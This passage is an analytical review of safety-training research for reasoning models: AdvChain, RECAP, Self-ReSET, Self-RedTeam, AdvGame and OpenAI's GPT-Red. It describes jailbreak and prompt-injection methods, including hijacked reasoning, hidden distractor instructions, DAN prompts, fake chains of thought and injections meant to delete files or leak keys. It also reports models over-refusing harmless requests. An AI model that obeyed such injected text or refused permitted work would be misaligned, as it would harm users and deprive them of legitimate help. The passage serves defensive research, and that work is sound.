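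To measure it, they collected reasoning from DeepSeek-R1-7B and from a version of it fine-tuned on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples of safe reasoning. GPT-4o scored every step from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (clearly harmful). They kept only the chains that began with safe steps and ended in a harmful answer. In these, the average score was often below 1.5 at the start and above 4 by the end. They scored helpfulness instead when the models wrongly refused harmless requests, and the average fell from above 4.5 to below 2 in many of the later steps.

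The selection explains part of this pattern. Chains chosen because they start safe and end harmful must show a rising average score, however rare they are. A gradual rise in the average also doesn't mean that any single chain drifted gradually. Suppose four chains each jump straight from 1 to 5, the first a quarter of the way through, the second at halfway, the third at three quarters and the fourth at the end. Their average at those points is 2, 3, 4 and 5, although no chain snowballed.

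An experiment that changes the early steps is better evidence that they matter. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, took the first 200 words of a weak model's reasoning about harmful requests and had stronger models continue from there. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, answered 72.2% of the requests safely on its own, but only 35.1% when it continued the weak model's reasoning. Conversely, a model with seven billion parameters went from 35.9% to 63.6% when it continued from the largest model's reasoning. Models therefore tend to follow the reasoning they are given, but 200 words is a large change, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether a small mistake would be enough to redirect them.

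### How the samples are built

Zhu and colleagues made two kinds of sample. In a temptation-correction sample, the request is harmful, and the reasoning starts to justify helping before it turns back to a refusal. In a hesitation-correction sample, the request is harmless, and the reasoning wrongly concludes that the request should be refused before it returns to helping.

Both start from an ordinary, sound chain of reasoning. A strong "teacher" model finds a plausible place to interrupt it and inserts the fault. It then writes a correction that explains what was wrong with the fault, and the original chain resumes. The teacher can polish the result so that it reads smoothly. These two examples are invented:

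| Part | Temptation, then correction | Hesitation, then correction |
|---|---|---|
| Request | How to open a sister's locked diary without her noticing | How to shoot a wedding in poor light |
| Opening | The diary is private and she hasn't agreed to this. | The user wants good pictures in a dark church. |
| Fault | Still, he may be worried about her, and it's a cheap lock. I could start with the catch. | But "shoot" might mean an attack on the guests. I should refuse. |
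| Correction | No, his worry doesn't give him permission, and explaining the catch would help him get in. | No, nothing here suggests a weapon. People "shoot" photographs. |
| Rest of the chain | I'll decline and suggest that he talk to her. | A lens with a wide aperture would help most. |
| Answer | A polite refusal | Advice on lenses and settings |

The finished set has 1,000 samples, 800 with a temptation and 200 with a hesitation. The requests and the sound reasoning came from STAR-1 and a companion set of harmless prompts, so the teacher only had to write the faults and corrections. When Zhu and colleagues varied the mix but kept the total at 1,000, more temptation samples made the model harder to attack, and more hesitation samples made it refuse fewer harmless requests.

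### Practising the fault as well as the correction

Training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the whole sample. Write *b* for the opening, *f* for the fault, *c* for the correction and *e* for the rest of the chain, with *x* and *y* as the request and the answer. Training raises the log-probability of the sample, which splits into four terms:

$$\log p_\theta(b,f,c,e,y \mid x) = \log p_\theta(b \mid x) + \log p_\theta(f \mid x,b) + \log p_\theta(c \mid x,b,f) + \log p_\theta(e,y \mid x,b,f,c)$$

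The third term serves the method's purpose by making the correction more likely once the fault has occurred, but the second term makes the fault itself more likely. A model that learned all 800 temptation samples perfectly would start every refusal with reasoning in favor of helping. A developer could drop the second term, so that the model still has the fault in its context but isn't trained to produce it.

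Zhu and colleagues judged only the final answers, so it is unclear whether this does any harm. A model could pass all their safety tests while writing more harmful material in its reasoning than before, which would matter wherever users can read the reasoning.

### Fewer harmful answers, with few extra refusals

Zhu and colleagues trained five open models, two from the DeepSeek-R1 family and three from Qwen3, ranging from 0.6 to 7 billion parameters. Three of the methods they compared with AdvChain also used 1,000 samples each. STAR-1 bases its safe reasoning on written policies, SafeChain filters generated responses with a safety classifier, and UnsafeChain rewrites a model's failed refusals into safe responses. A fourth method, RealSafe-R1, used 15,000 samples.

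The first four columns below give the attack success rate, here the share of prompts whose answers the safety model LlamaGuard3 classified as unsafe. The last column gives the share of harmless prompts in the XSTest benchmark that the tested model refused.

| Model and training | Direct requests (HarmBench) | Jailbreaks (SafeUnlearning) | Jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | Hijacked reasoning | Harmless prompts refused |
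|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, untrained | 51.0% | 45.35% | 26.0% | 74.67% | 16.8% |
| STAR-1 | 8.0% | 28.05% | 17.33% | 54.67% | 42.0% |
| SafeChain | 38.0% | 39.65% | 24.0% | 44.0% | 28.8% |
| UnsafeChain | 26.0% | 34.86% | 19.33% | 60.67% | 24.8% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 2.0% | 8.14% | 4.8% | 14.67% | 66.4% |
| AdvChain | 4.5% | 9.3% | 9.0% | 9.33% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 24.0% | 79.07% | 24.8% | 30.0% | 10.8% |
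| STAR-1 | 2.5% | 37.21% | 13.33% | 12.67% | 26.8% |
| SafeChain | 33.0% | 36.05% | 19.33% | 14.0% | 15.4% |
| UnsafeChain | 17.0% | 52.33% | 20.66% | 39.33% | 16.0% |
| AdvChain | 4.0% | 17.44% | 10.68% | 8.67% | 12.5% |

STAR-1 is the most informative comparison, because AdvChain's temptation samples are rewritten STAR-1 samples. The two perform similarly on direct requests, with STAR-1 slightly ahead on Qwen3-4B. AdvChain does clearly better on jailbreaks, which suggests that training on faulty reasoning and its correction helps most when an attacker is manipulating the model's reasoning.

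RealSafe-R1 gave fewer harmful answers than AdvChain in nine of ten comparisons on direct requests and jailbreaks, but it refused two thirds of the harmless prompts. AdvChain's refusal rate on harmless prompts stayed within about two percentage points of the untrained models' rate, which is a good result, though still a small increase in over-refusal.

It is less certain that the hesitation samples caused the difference. According to Peng and colleagues, STAR-1's safety set consists mainly of harmful prompts, so AdvChain's 200 harmless prompts with helpful answers may be enough to explain it. Training on the same 200 prompts without the hesitation would settle this. The refusal measure is also rough because it is based on matching certain phrases in the response. On hijacked reasoning, the untrained DeepSeek model's responses were counted as refusals 35.33% of the time and as unsafe 74.67%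 of the time. These add up to 110%, so some responses were counted as both.

AdvChain training barely changed the models' mathematics and programming ability. On a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the DeepSeek model went from 92.8% to 93.4% and Qwen3-4B from 97.0% to 96.2%. Both lost about two points on the harder AIME competition and about one point or less on programming.

### How new the attacks were

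AdvChain's gains on SafeUnlearning and WildJailbreak are good evidence that its protection extends beyond the form of attack used in training. The jailbreaks in these tests disguise the request, whereas AdvChain's training samples put the adversarial part in the reasoning.

The hijacking test is much closer to the training data. Zhu and colleagues took cases in which the untrained DeepSeek-R1-7B refused correctly, had a teacher model insert a "pivot" towards helping, and gave each model the altered reasoning to continue. Nearly the same procedure produced the temptation samples, so the test shows resistance to new wordings of a known kind of attack. The test also has only 150 cases. On Qwen3-4B, the attack succeeded 13 times against AdvChain and 19 times against STAR-1, which is not a large gap.

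Zhu and colleagues call this attack adaptive, but it adapts to the undefended model. An attack adapted to AdvChain itself could exploit the hesitation samples, which train the model to dismiss a safety concern as a false alarm. The attacker could write reasoning that treats the refusal as the "mistake" and helping as the "correction". Zhu and colleagues report no such test.

AdvChain describes its goal as "dynamic self-correction", which refers to what happens within one answer, as it does in Thought Purity. The training is static, since the teacher wrote all 1,000 samples in advance and the model saw the same ones in each of five passes. No step in the procedure identifies the faults that the partly trained model is still prone to.

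### Distracting tasks: imitation against preference

AdvChain uses only imitation. In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared imitation with training on preferences as defenses against an attack that doesn't ask for anything harmful. The attacker hides an unrelated task in the prompt, such as a competition mathematics problem or a logic puzzle, along with an instruction that serves the attacker. On multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, the instruction was to choose option E.

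DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on these questions fell from 89.2% to below 1%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 99.0% to between 84.9% and 89.9%. Simple arithmetic often lowered accuracy as much as a hard problem did. The puzzle may not have been necessary here, because prompt injections without one also took DeepSeek-R1 below 1%. In 75% of the cases where DeepSeek-R1 was distracted, its reasoning followed the hidden task but its answer gave no sign of it.

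To build the defence, Zhang and colleagues inserted distracting tasks into ordinary prompts and had three other reasoning models respond. A judge model selected the correct, undistracted responses. After further filtering, they used 5,100 of these for supervised fine-tuning and 1,500 pairs of good and bad responses for DPO, which Critical-CoT also uses in its second stage. The paper somewhat loosely calls DPO reinforcement learning.

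The table shows accuracy on the general-knowledge questions, averaged over three types of distracting task:

| Model | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | DPO only | Supervised only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 80.3% | 13.7% | 14.4% | 60.7% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 55.8% | 57.8% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 74.9% | 7.2% | 7.6% | 54.5% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 63.2% | 30.2% | 30.0% | 38.5% | 39.0% |

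In AdvChain, supervised training produced nearly all the improvement, whereas in Critical-CoT, DPO alone recovered almost all the lost accuracy. The two studies don't show that either kind of training is generally better, because they used different attacks and models, and AdvChain's supervised stage also had more than three times as much data.

The gains also vary considerably by task. The abstract's improvement of "over 50 points" holds for Qwen3-8B on general knowledge and on judging other models' answers. For DeepSeek-Llama-8B, the paper reports a gain of 39.9 points in following instructions, to 56.6%, but the 56.6% is the sum of the results for the three distracting tasks. Their average is 18.9%, a gain of about two points.

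Zhang and colleagues also claim that reinforcement learning on checkable answers makes models easier to distract. Their table shows the opposite, probably because its column headings are swapped, so the claim needs checking before anyone relies on it.

The defence can make responses much longer, even when there is no attack. After both stages, Phi-4-mini-reasoning wrote about 13,000 tokens per competition mathematics problem without an attack, compared with about 4,000 before. The tests used the same types of distracting task as the training data, so they don't show whether the defence works against new types.

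### Rewarding recovery from a bad opening

Peng and colleagues pursue the same aim as AdvChain but use reinforcement learning. Their method, RECAP, starts some of the model's attempts from a flawed opening that another model wrote. The opening favours helping with a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. The model has to continue from there, and its reward depends on the final answer. The algorithm is a variant of GRPO that skips groups of attempts that all earn the same reward.

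The update covers only what the model writes after the opening. In terms of the formula above, this trains the model to correct the fault but not to produce it. The model also has to work out the correction itself, whereas AdvChain gives it one to copy.

On DeepSeek-Llama-8B, Peng and colleagues compared RECAP with the same reinforcement learning without flawed openings. When given a flawed opening at test time, the RECAP model answered safely 98.7% of the time, compared with 79.2% for the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. On WildJailbreak prompts, with no tampering in the reasoning, the RECAP model answered safely 88.8% of the time and the other model 72.9%. The RECAP model also helped with 91.9% of the harmless XSTest prompts, slightly more than before training.

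The openings had to be flawed to improve safety. Training with safe openings left the model less safe than training with none, presumably because it could earn the reward by continuing from them. Using flawed openings for every harmful request was worse than using them for half, since the model then got no practice in starting its reasoning well. AdvChain avoids this second problem because its loss includes the sound opening.

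Peng and colleagues also designed an attack on the model's recovery. Each time the model corrected the flawed opening, they told it to ignore the discussion so far and gave it the same opening again. After three rounds, 97.4% of RECAP's answers were still safe, compared with 69.7% for ordinary reinforcement learning. This test is more demanding than any in AdvChain, although the attack repeats a fixed sentence instead of searching for one that works.

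### Learning from the model's own mistakes

RECAP's flawed openings, like AdvChain's samples, come from other models and stay the same throughout training. In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that such examples cover only a small part of what can go wrong, and that a model's typical errors change during training. They cite AdvChain among the methods with this weakness.

Their alternative is to collect the errors during training. A guard model checks the reasoning as the defender writes it. If the guard flags two consecutive tokens as unsafe, the procedure stores the chain up to the first unsafe token. Later attempts start from these stored fragments and receive a reward of 1 for a safe answer and 0 otherwise. The store has a limited size and discards the oldest fragments first, so its contents reflect the model's current mistakes.

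On WildJailbreak, 91.3% of responses from a 7B DeepSeek-Qwen model were safe after AdvChain training, compared with 74.9% after RECAP training on the same training prompts. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 95.1% and 80.2%. The gap was much smaller for a DeepSeek-Llama model, at 94.6% and 93.0%, so the size of AdvChain's advantage depends on the model.

A harder test used H-CoT, an attack whose reasoning gradually makes a harmful request seem less serious. RECAP resisted it in 2% of cases on the DeepSeek-Qwen model and 10.5% on the DeepSeek-Llama model. Self-ReSET resisted it in 23.5% and 37% of cases, so it still failed most of the time. RECAP's near-perfect scores against flawed openings evidently didn't carry over to this subtler attack. AdvChain's low rate on its own hijacking test might not carry over either, but neither Peng and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues included AdvChain in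 their comparisons.

Self-ReSET is partly dynamic. The flawed reasoning changes as the defender changes, but the 3,000 prompts that provoke it are fixed, and no attacker looks for prompts that would provoke worse reasoning.

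## One model plays attacker and defender: Self-RedTeam

In Self-RedTeam, a single model plays both attacker and defender. Unlike in Self-ReSET, the prompts also change during training, because the attacker keeps writing new ones against the current defender. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, June 2025) introduced the method, and Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) presented a revised version at ICML. The training made all the tested models harder to jailbreak, but it's less clear how much of the gain comes from the attacker's adaptation.

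The attacker and defender both reason before they write, but neither attacks the other's reasoning. The attacks are disguised harmful requests, so the results concern jailbreaks in general and are only indirectly relevant to planted triggers and fake chains of thought.

### One round of the game

1. The model receives a seed prompt and instructions to play the attacker. The seed is either harmful, such as a request for a program that deletes government files, or harmless but similar in form, such as a request for a program that reads public ones.
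2. The model reasons in private and then rewrites the seed. A harmful seed should become harder to recognise but keep its purpose. A harmless seed should come to look suspicious.
3. The same model, now with the defender's instructions, receives only the rewritten prompt. It also reasons in private before it replies.
4. A judge model called WildGuard reads the rewritten prompt and the reply. It decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.
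5. Both players earn rewards that depend on these labels.
6. After a batch of games, one update changes the model's parameters, using the rewards from both roles.

Each player's reasoning is private because the training program removes it before passing the text on. The defender never receives the attacker's plan, and the judge receives neither player's reasoning. The main reward is therefore an outcome reward. The only reward tied to the reasoning is for putting it between the right tags, so nothing discourages harmful material inside it.

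The update uses REINFORCE++, a relative of GRPO. The model plays each prompt only once, so there is no group of attempts to compare. Instead, the method subtracts from each reward a small penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, then calculates the advantage using the mean and standard deviation for the same role across the batch. Liu and colleagues found it critical to treat the roles separately. Suppose two attacks earn −2 and 0, so the replies to them earn 2 and 0. The average of all four rewards is 0, which would give the better attack an advantage of 0, but the average for the attacks alone is −1, which gives it a positive advantage.

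### Why the game needs harmless seeds

If every prompt were harmful, the defender could win by refusing everything. Half the seeds are therefore harmless, and the defender loses points for refusing them. The table shows the rewards from the judge's labels if each label is worth one point (an invented weight):

| Prompt | Reply | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 | −2 |
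| Harmful | Safe reply that doesn't refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | 2 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | 2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

If all the prompts are harmful, a defender that always refuses earns the maximum reward of 2 every time. If half are harmless, that defender averages 1, while one that can tell the two kinds apart still earns 2.

This only works if the harmless seeds stay harmless after the rewrite, so the attacker earns a further reward when the judge gives the rewritten prompt the same label as the seed. Because the check compares only labels, a rewrite can change the seed's meaning and still earn the reward. In one of the paper's examples, the attacker turned a question about what led to the rise of the Khmer Rouge into a different but still harmless question about which "cryptic prophecy" had triggered the Cambodian civil war.

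The check also limits which attacks the defender faces. A harmful rewrite may be so well disguised that the judge labels it harmless. A real attacker would want such a prompt, but in training the attacker loses the extra reward for it, and the defender loses a point if it correctly refuses.

### What the equilibrium promises

Write $\pi_A$ for the attacker's strategy, which gives every possible prompt *a* a probability, and $\pi_D$ for the defender's, which does the same for every reply *d* to a given prompt. The formal game is:

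$$\min_{\pi_A}\; \max_{\pi_D}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_A,\; d \sim \pi_D(\cdot \mid a)}\big[\, r(a, d)\,\big]$$

The reward *r* is −1 for an unsafe reply and between 0 and 1 for a safe one. The defender tries to raise the average reward and the attacker tries to lower it. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain equals the other's loss.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Liu and colleagues prove that at such an equilibrium the defender replies safely to every prompt. The proof is short:

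1. Suppose that the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt.
2. An attacker that always sends this prompt brings the average reward down to −1.
3. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the average reward at the equilibrium is −1.
4. But a defender that refuses everything would earn at least 0, because a refusal is safe. The defender could gain by switching, so this was not an equilibrium.

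The result covers prompts that the attacker never sent in training, so it is stronger than any guarantee based on a fixed list of attacks. However, it applies at an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not show that training reaches one. "Safe" also means safe according to the judge. A defender that refuses everything would meet the same standard, so the theorem does not guarantee that the defender is useful.

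The proof also doesn't cover the game used in the experiments, which adds rewards for format and faithful rewriting. Liu and colleagues treat these rewards as limits on the allowed strategies and state that the theorem then applies unchanged, but the limits rule out both strategies the proof depends on. The attacker must remain able to write harmless prompts, so it can't always send the same harmful one, and the defender must not refuse harmless requests, so it can't refuse everything. A modified proof might still work.

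### How self-play can go in circles

Training may fail to settle even in a very small game. Suppose there are two attacks, A and B, and three possible defences, with these invented success rates:

| Defence trained on | Attack A succeeds | Attack B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 5% | 80% |
| B only | 80% | 5% |
| Both | 25% | 25% |

The attacker starts with A, and the defender trains on it until A works only 5% of the time. The attacker switches to B, which now works 80% of the time. The defender trains on B and forgets how to resist A, so the attacker goes back to A. Each side improves against its current opponent, but the defender never gets safer. A developer who measures the attacker's success rate just after each of the defender's turns will see 5% every time and may think the problem is solved.

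Training on both attacks holds the success rate of each to 25%, so the attacker gains nothing by switching. But this defence lasts only if the training attacks stay mixed. If a share *p* of them are A, the average success rate against the A-only defence is 5*p* + 80(1 − *p*) per cent. This falls below 25% once *p* exceeds about 73%, and the defender then does better by specialising in A again. By symmetry, each attack has to make up at least about 27% of the mix.

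*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) traces the problem to self-play's assumption that a player who beats the latest opponent also beats all earlier ones. This assumption fails in games such as rock-paper-scissors. In *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020), almost all the saved versions from simple self-play in repeated rock-paper-scissors alternated between winning and losing.

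One remedy is to train against a uniform mixture of all earlier opponents. In the example, this would keep A and B close to half each. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that uniform sampling wastes many games on weak opponents and describes a variant that picks the hardest opponents more often.

Self-RedTeam does not keep earlier versions of the attacker. The share of the defender's replies that were harmless settled near 100% during training, which is evidence against large swings like those in the example. But those replies were only to the current attacker. Replaying attacks from earlier in training against the finished defender would test directly for forgetting, and Liu and colleagues report no such test.

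### Self-play against a fixed set of prompts

Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Three were Qwen2.5 models, and the other two were Llama 3.1 8B and a copy of it with its refusals removed. None was a reasoning model before this training. The seeds came from a set of 26,000 prompts, half of which went to the defender without a rewrite.

For comparison, the researchers trained a defender on fixed prompts, without an attacker. They also ran each method with and without supervised fine-tuning on 30,000 examples of the model's own ordinary answers, because training on the game alone made the model worse at conversation. The full method includes this fine-tuning.

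The first three columns of figures give the attack success rate, the share of test prompts that drew a harmful reply. The DAN prompts tell the model to play a character without rules. The next column gives the share of harmless prompts, written to look like jailbreaks, that the model answered. The last gives its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares its answers to ordinary questions with a stronger model's.

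| Model and training | WildJailbreak | HarmBench jailbreaks | DAN | Harmless prompts answered | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 74.2% | 13.1% | 21.7% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed prompts | 51.4% | 8.3% | 12.2% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Self-play, no reasoning | 30.8% | 3.1% | 8.2% | 94.8% | 37.7% |
| Fixed prompts + fine-tuning | 50.5% | 8.4% | 10.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
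| Self-play + fine-tuning | 37.2% | 6.4% | 10.6% | 96.9% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 67.5% | 25.9% | 54.0% | 98.4% | 24.7% |
| Fixed prompts | 34.5% | 13.9% | 19.7% | 95.2% | 21.9% |
| Self-play | 14.0% | 10.9% | 24.6% | 85.2% | 17.7% |
| Self-play, no reasoning | 2.4% | 5.5% | 14.0% | 52.8% | 23.3% |
| Fixed prompts + fine-tuning | 25.9% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 94.1% | 22.6% |
| Self-play + fine-tuning | 21.4% | 14.4% | 23.9% | 93.6% | 21.4% |

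The full method halved the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on Qwen and cut it by two thirds on Llama. These figures are more informative than the abstract's "up to 95%", which refers to plain harmful requests. Llama already refused most of those, and its failure rate on them fell from 6.3% to 0.3%.

Self-play's advantage over fixed prompts is narrower. With the extra fine-tuning, it did better on WildJailbreak by 13 points with Qwen and 4.5 with Llama, but slightly worse on DAN with both models. WildJailbreak is also the test closest to the training, because the training seeds come from the same dataset.

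Even this comparison probably favours self-play. According to the paper, the fixed prompts were undisguised requests, so the defender trained on them seems never to have practised on a jailbreak. A fairer comparison would use a defender trained on a fixed list of disguised requests. Without one, the results can't separate the benefit of an adapting attacker from the benefit of training on disguised requests.

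Self-play also helped against attackers that adapt to the trained model. PAIR, in which another model keeps revising a prompt in response to the target's replies, succeeded 10.8% of the time against the trained Qwen2.5-14B and 21.8% against the original. A different judge graded these attacks, so the improvement doesn't come only from fitting the model to WildGuard's judgments. The gains were much smaller against X-Teaming, which spreads a harmful request over several turns, while the training game has only one. On 50 harmful tasks, X-Teaming's success rate fell from 76% to 66% on Qwen2.5-14B (five tasks) and from 88% to 80% on the 7B model (four tasks).

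### How varied the attacks are

The cycling example shows why a defender needs varied practice. To test whether self-play provides it, Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a fixed defender. They then had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from late in each attacker's training into 35 known tactics. The attacker with the fixed defender wrapped its request in a detailed story 86.3% of the time, while the self-play attacker used no tactic more than 29.8% of the time. The attacker with the fixed defender also wrote about disinformation campaigns whatever the topic of its seeds.

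This is good evidence that an adapting defender keeps the attacker from settling on one trick. Even so, five tactics account for over 99% of the self-play attacks. All five are ways of phrasing a request, such as playing it down or giving it a noble purpose.

On a second measure, which tracks how much the attacks differ in meaning, the untrained attacker scored 0.832 and the self-play attacker 0.866. Self-play therefore seems mostly to preserve variety that training against a fixed defender destroys. According to the paper's appendix, the self-play attacks were also nearly three times as surprising to the original model as that model's own attacks. The main text instead attributes the lower figure to the attacker trained against a fixed defender. Because the appendix contradicts this, the comparison doesn't show that self-play has an advantage over that training method.

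In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and Minnich (2026) train the attacker and the defender in alternation and find that GRPO tends to make the attacks more alike over time, so updating both sides doesn't guarantee varied attacks. *GPT-Red* (2026) instead trains one attacker against a collection of different defenders.

### Removing the private reasoning

Attacks on Llama succeeded less often without reasoning, but the model answered only 52.8% of the disguised harmless prompts. Liu and colleagues compare this with 93.6% for the full method and conclude that the reasoning is critical for Llama. But the full method also includes the extra fine-tuning. Self-play with reasoning and no fine-tuning reached 85.2%, so the reasoning accounts for about 32 points of the 41-point gap. On Qwen2.5-14B, the reasoning made less than a point of difference.

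The lower attack success without reasoning is therefore partly due to over-refusal. The model still answered 98.5% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words but don't imitate jailbreaks. It had apparently learned to refuse anything structured like an attack, which testing on XSTest alone would not have revealed.

Reasoning also lowered Qwen's AlpacaEval score from 37.7% to 21.0%, and only the extra fine-tuning brought the score back up.

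### Separate models for the two roles

Liu and colleagues use one model mainly to save memory. Self-play took 44 to 48% longer than training on fixed prompts but needed no additional graphics memory. The drawback is that what the model learns as defender can affect how it attacks. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker refused to write 25.27% of its attacks, compared with about 0.1% or less on the Qwen models.

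Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, also object to using one model for both roles because, they argue, a model that can write harmful attacks when given the right instructions is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Liu and colleagues partly concede this, since they recommend extra safeguards to stop users from activating the attacker's role.

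Paulus and colleagues propose an alternative, AdvGame, which trains two separate models at the same time. The attacker writes two versions of each seed, and the defender writes two replies to each version. A judge compares the replies in pairs, and the models learn from its choices through DPO, which trains on preferred and rejected responses. For a harmful seed, the preferred reply is a "deflection", which offers safe information on a related subject instead of a flat refusal.

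AdvGame uses a non-zero-sum game. Paulus and colleagues argue that if the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, it can win by making the defender write gibberish, which teaches the defender little about safety. Their attacker instead tries to make the defender mistake harmful requests for harmless ones, or the reverse. It wins on harmful seeds when the defender complies and on harmless seeds when the defender deflects.

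They also claim that their game has a unique Nash equilibrium, but the claim assumes that the defender can choose a different reply for each combination of seed and rewritten prompt. The real defender sees only the rewritten prompt. If harmful and harmless seeds can lead to the same prompt, the best reply depends on how often that prompt comes from each kind of seed, and the claim no longer applies directly.

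The table gives their results for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame. PAIR and GCG attacked each finished model directly. GCG appends an optimised string of gibberish to the request.

| Model and training | WildJailbreak | DAN | PAIR | GCG | Disguised harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 69.6% | 36.3% | 45.0% | 61.6% | 100.0% |
| Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 36.3% | 37.2% | 23.4% | 98.4% |
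| AdvGame | 8.5% | 10.3% | 7.2% | 25.3% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 58.6% | 49.3% | 42.5% | 42.8% | 98.8% |
| Self-RedTeam | 11.5% | 32.3% | 23.7% | 25.3% | 72.8% |
| AdvGame | 6.4% | 42.0% | 9.1% | 24.4% | 69.9% |

On Qwen, AdvGame was clearly better than Self-RedTeam against attacks in ordinary language. It had no lead against GCG, which uses gibberish that the attacker never wrote in training, although both methods cut GCG's success considerably. On Llama, AdvGame did worse than Self-RedTeam on DAN and refused nearly a third of the disguised harmless prompts. Paulus and colleagues blame these refusals on a weaker attacker that found too few convincing harmless prompts.

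These results don't show whether the roles should share a model, because AdvGame changes much else too. It also used far more computing power, training for up to 48 hours on 16 GPUs, compared with two to four hours on four GPUs for Self-RedTeam. The closest comparison is a version of AdvGame that scores replies one at a time and trains with GRPO. On Qwen, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against this version 22.3% of the time and DAN prompts 31.7%, which is better than Self-RedTeam but much worse than the full AdvGame.

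Paulus and colleagues also removed parts of AdvGame one by one on Qwen2.5-7B, including the attacker's training:

| Version | HarmBench jailbreaks | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker doesn't improve | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores replies one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaging over recent versions | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

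In the third row, the attacker still rewrites every seed, but it learns only to produce the right format. The Self-RedTeam experiments lack this comparison, in which the defender practises on disguised requests whether or not the attacker adapts. With the format-only attacker, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks fell from 69.6% to 16.6%. Letting the attacker adapt roughly halved that to 8.5%, but made almost no difference on HarmBench. The pairwise judge and the averaging each mattered more than the attacker's adaptation. With averaging, both players generate text using a running average of their recent parameters, which is meant to steady the training.

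## Self-play at the scale of a frontier model: GPT-Red and GPT-5.6

Self-RedTeam and AdvGame used open models with at most 14 billion parameters. In July 2026, OpenAI described self-play on a much larger scale in *GPT-Red*. It trained the attacker, also called GPT-Red, with about as much computation as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

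During self-play, the attacker learned to write fake chains of thought, which the defender treats as its own reasoning. OpenAI's researchers report that the attack was new when the attacker found it, although an outside group discovered it independently. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks in testing and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%, but OpenAI ran the tests, and attackers from the same project wrote most of the test attacks.

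### The training loop

GPT-Red mostly writes prompt injections. An indirect injection sits in material that an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task) reads, such as a web page or an email. A direct injection sits in the conversation, usually in the user's message, and is meant to override higher-ranked instructions. OpenAI trains its models to follow what it calls the instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by source, with the system message first, then the developer, then the user, and tool outputs last.

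The attacker and the defenders all start out as reasoning models. Each cycle of training has seven steps:

1. The training program picks a task, with a conversation and some files, and picks one of several defenders.
2. It picks the place where the attack will go, usually the output of a tool, and gives the attacker a goal, such as deleting files or sending a secret key to an outside address. It also gives the attacker some information about the task.
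3. The attacker drafts attacks, tries them on the defender and submits a final one. The program discards the trial runs.
4. The program checks that the attack is legitimate. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The program works out the rewards. It checks whether the attack reached its goal and whether the defender finished the user's task.
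7. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker and the defender.

As in AdvGame, the attacker and defender are separate models. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use, which avoids Paulus and colleagues' objection to Self-RedTeam.

OpenAI adapted most of the tasks from ones it already used to teach its models ordinary skills. For example, the program might pause a coding task and let the attacker rewrite a file that the defender is about to read. Other tasks involve web research, email, calendars and images. The attacker therefore practices on much of the work the finished models do.

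### Limits on the attacker

GPT-Red may change only one tool response or a small set of unimportant files in each task, because an attacker that could rewrite anything would win without finding a real weakness. It may not change files that hold the user's standing instructions to the agent, since an outsider normally couldn't. It usually receives the user's latest message and the original text that its attack will replace or alter.

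Ordinary programs and language models then check the result. They may require the attack to match the format the tool would return, or to stay within a length limit. When the attacker replaces a document with an image, the image must keep the facts that the user's task depends on. Otherwise the defender could fail the task even if it resisted the attack.

GPT-Red has better access than most real attackers in one respect. After a trial run, it sometimes gets a record of everything the defender did, and often the probabilities the defender assigned to its tokens. This makes sense for training because a defender that resists a well-informed attacker should also resist a less informed one. But it also makes GPT-Red's success rates a poor estimate of how often a real attack would work.

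### Trying an attack before submitting it

GPT-Red saves a draft to a file and sends it to the defender through a tool. The tool returns the defender's response and may add comments from judge models. GPT-Red can then edit the draft or write a program that tests many drafts at once.

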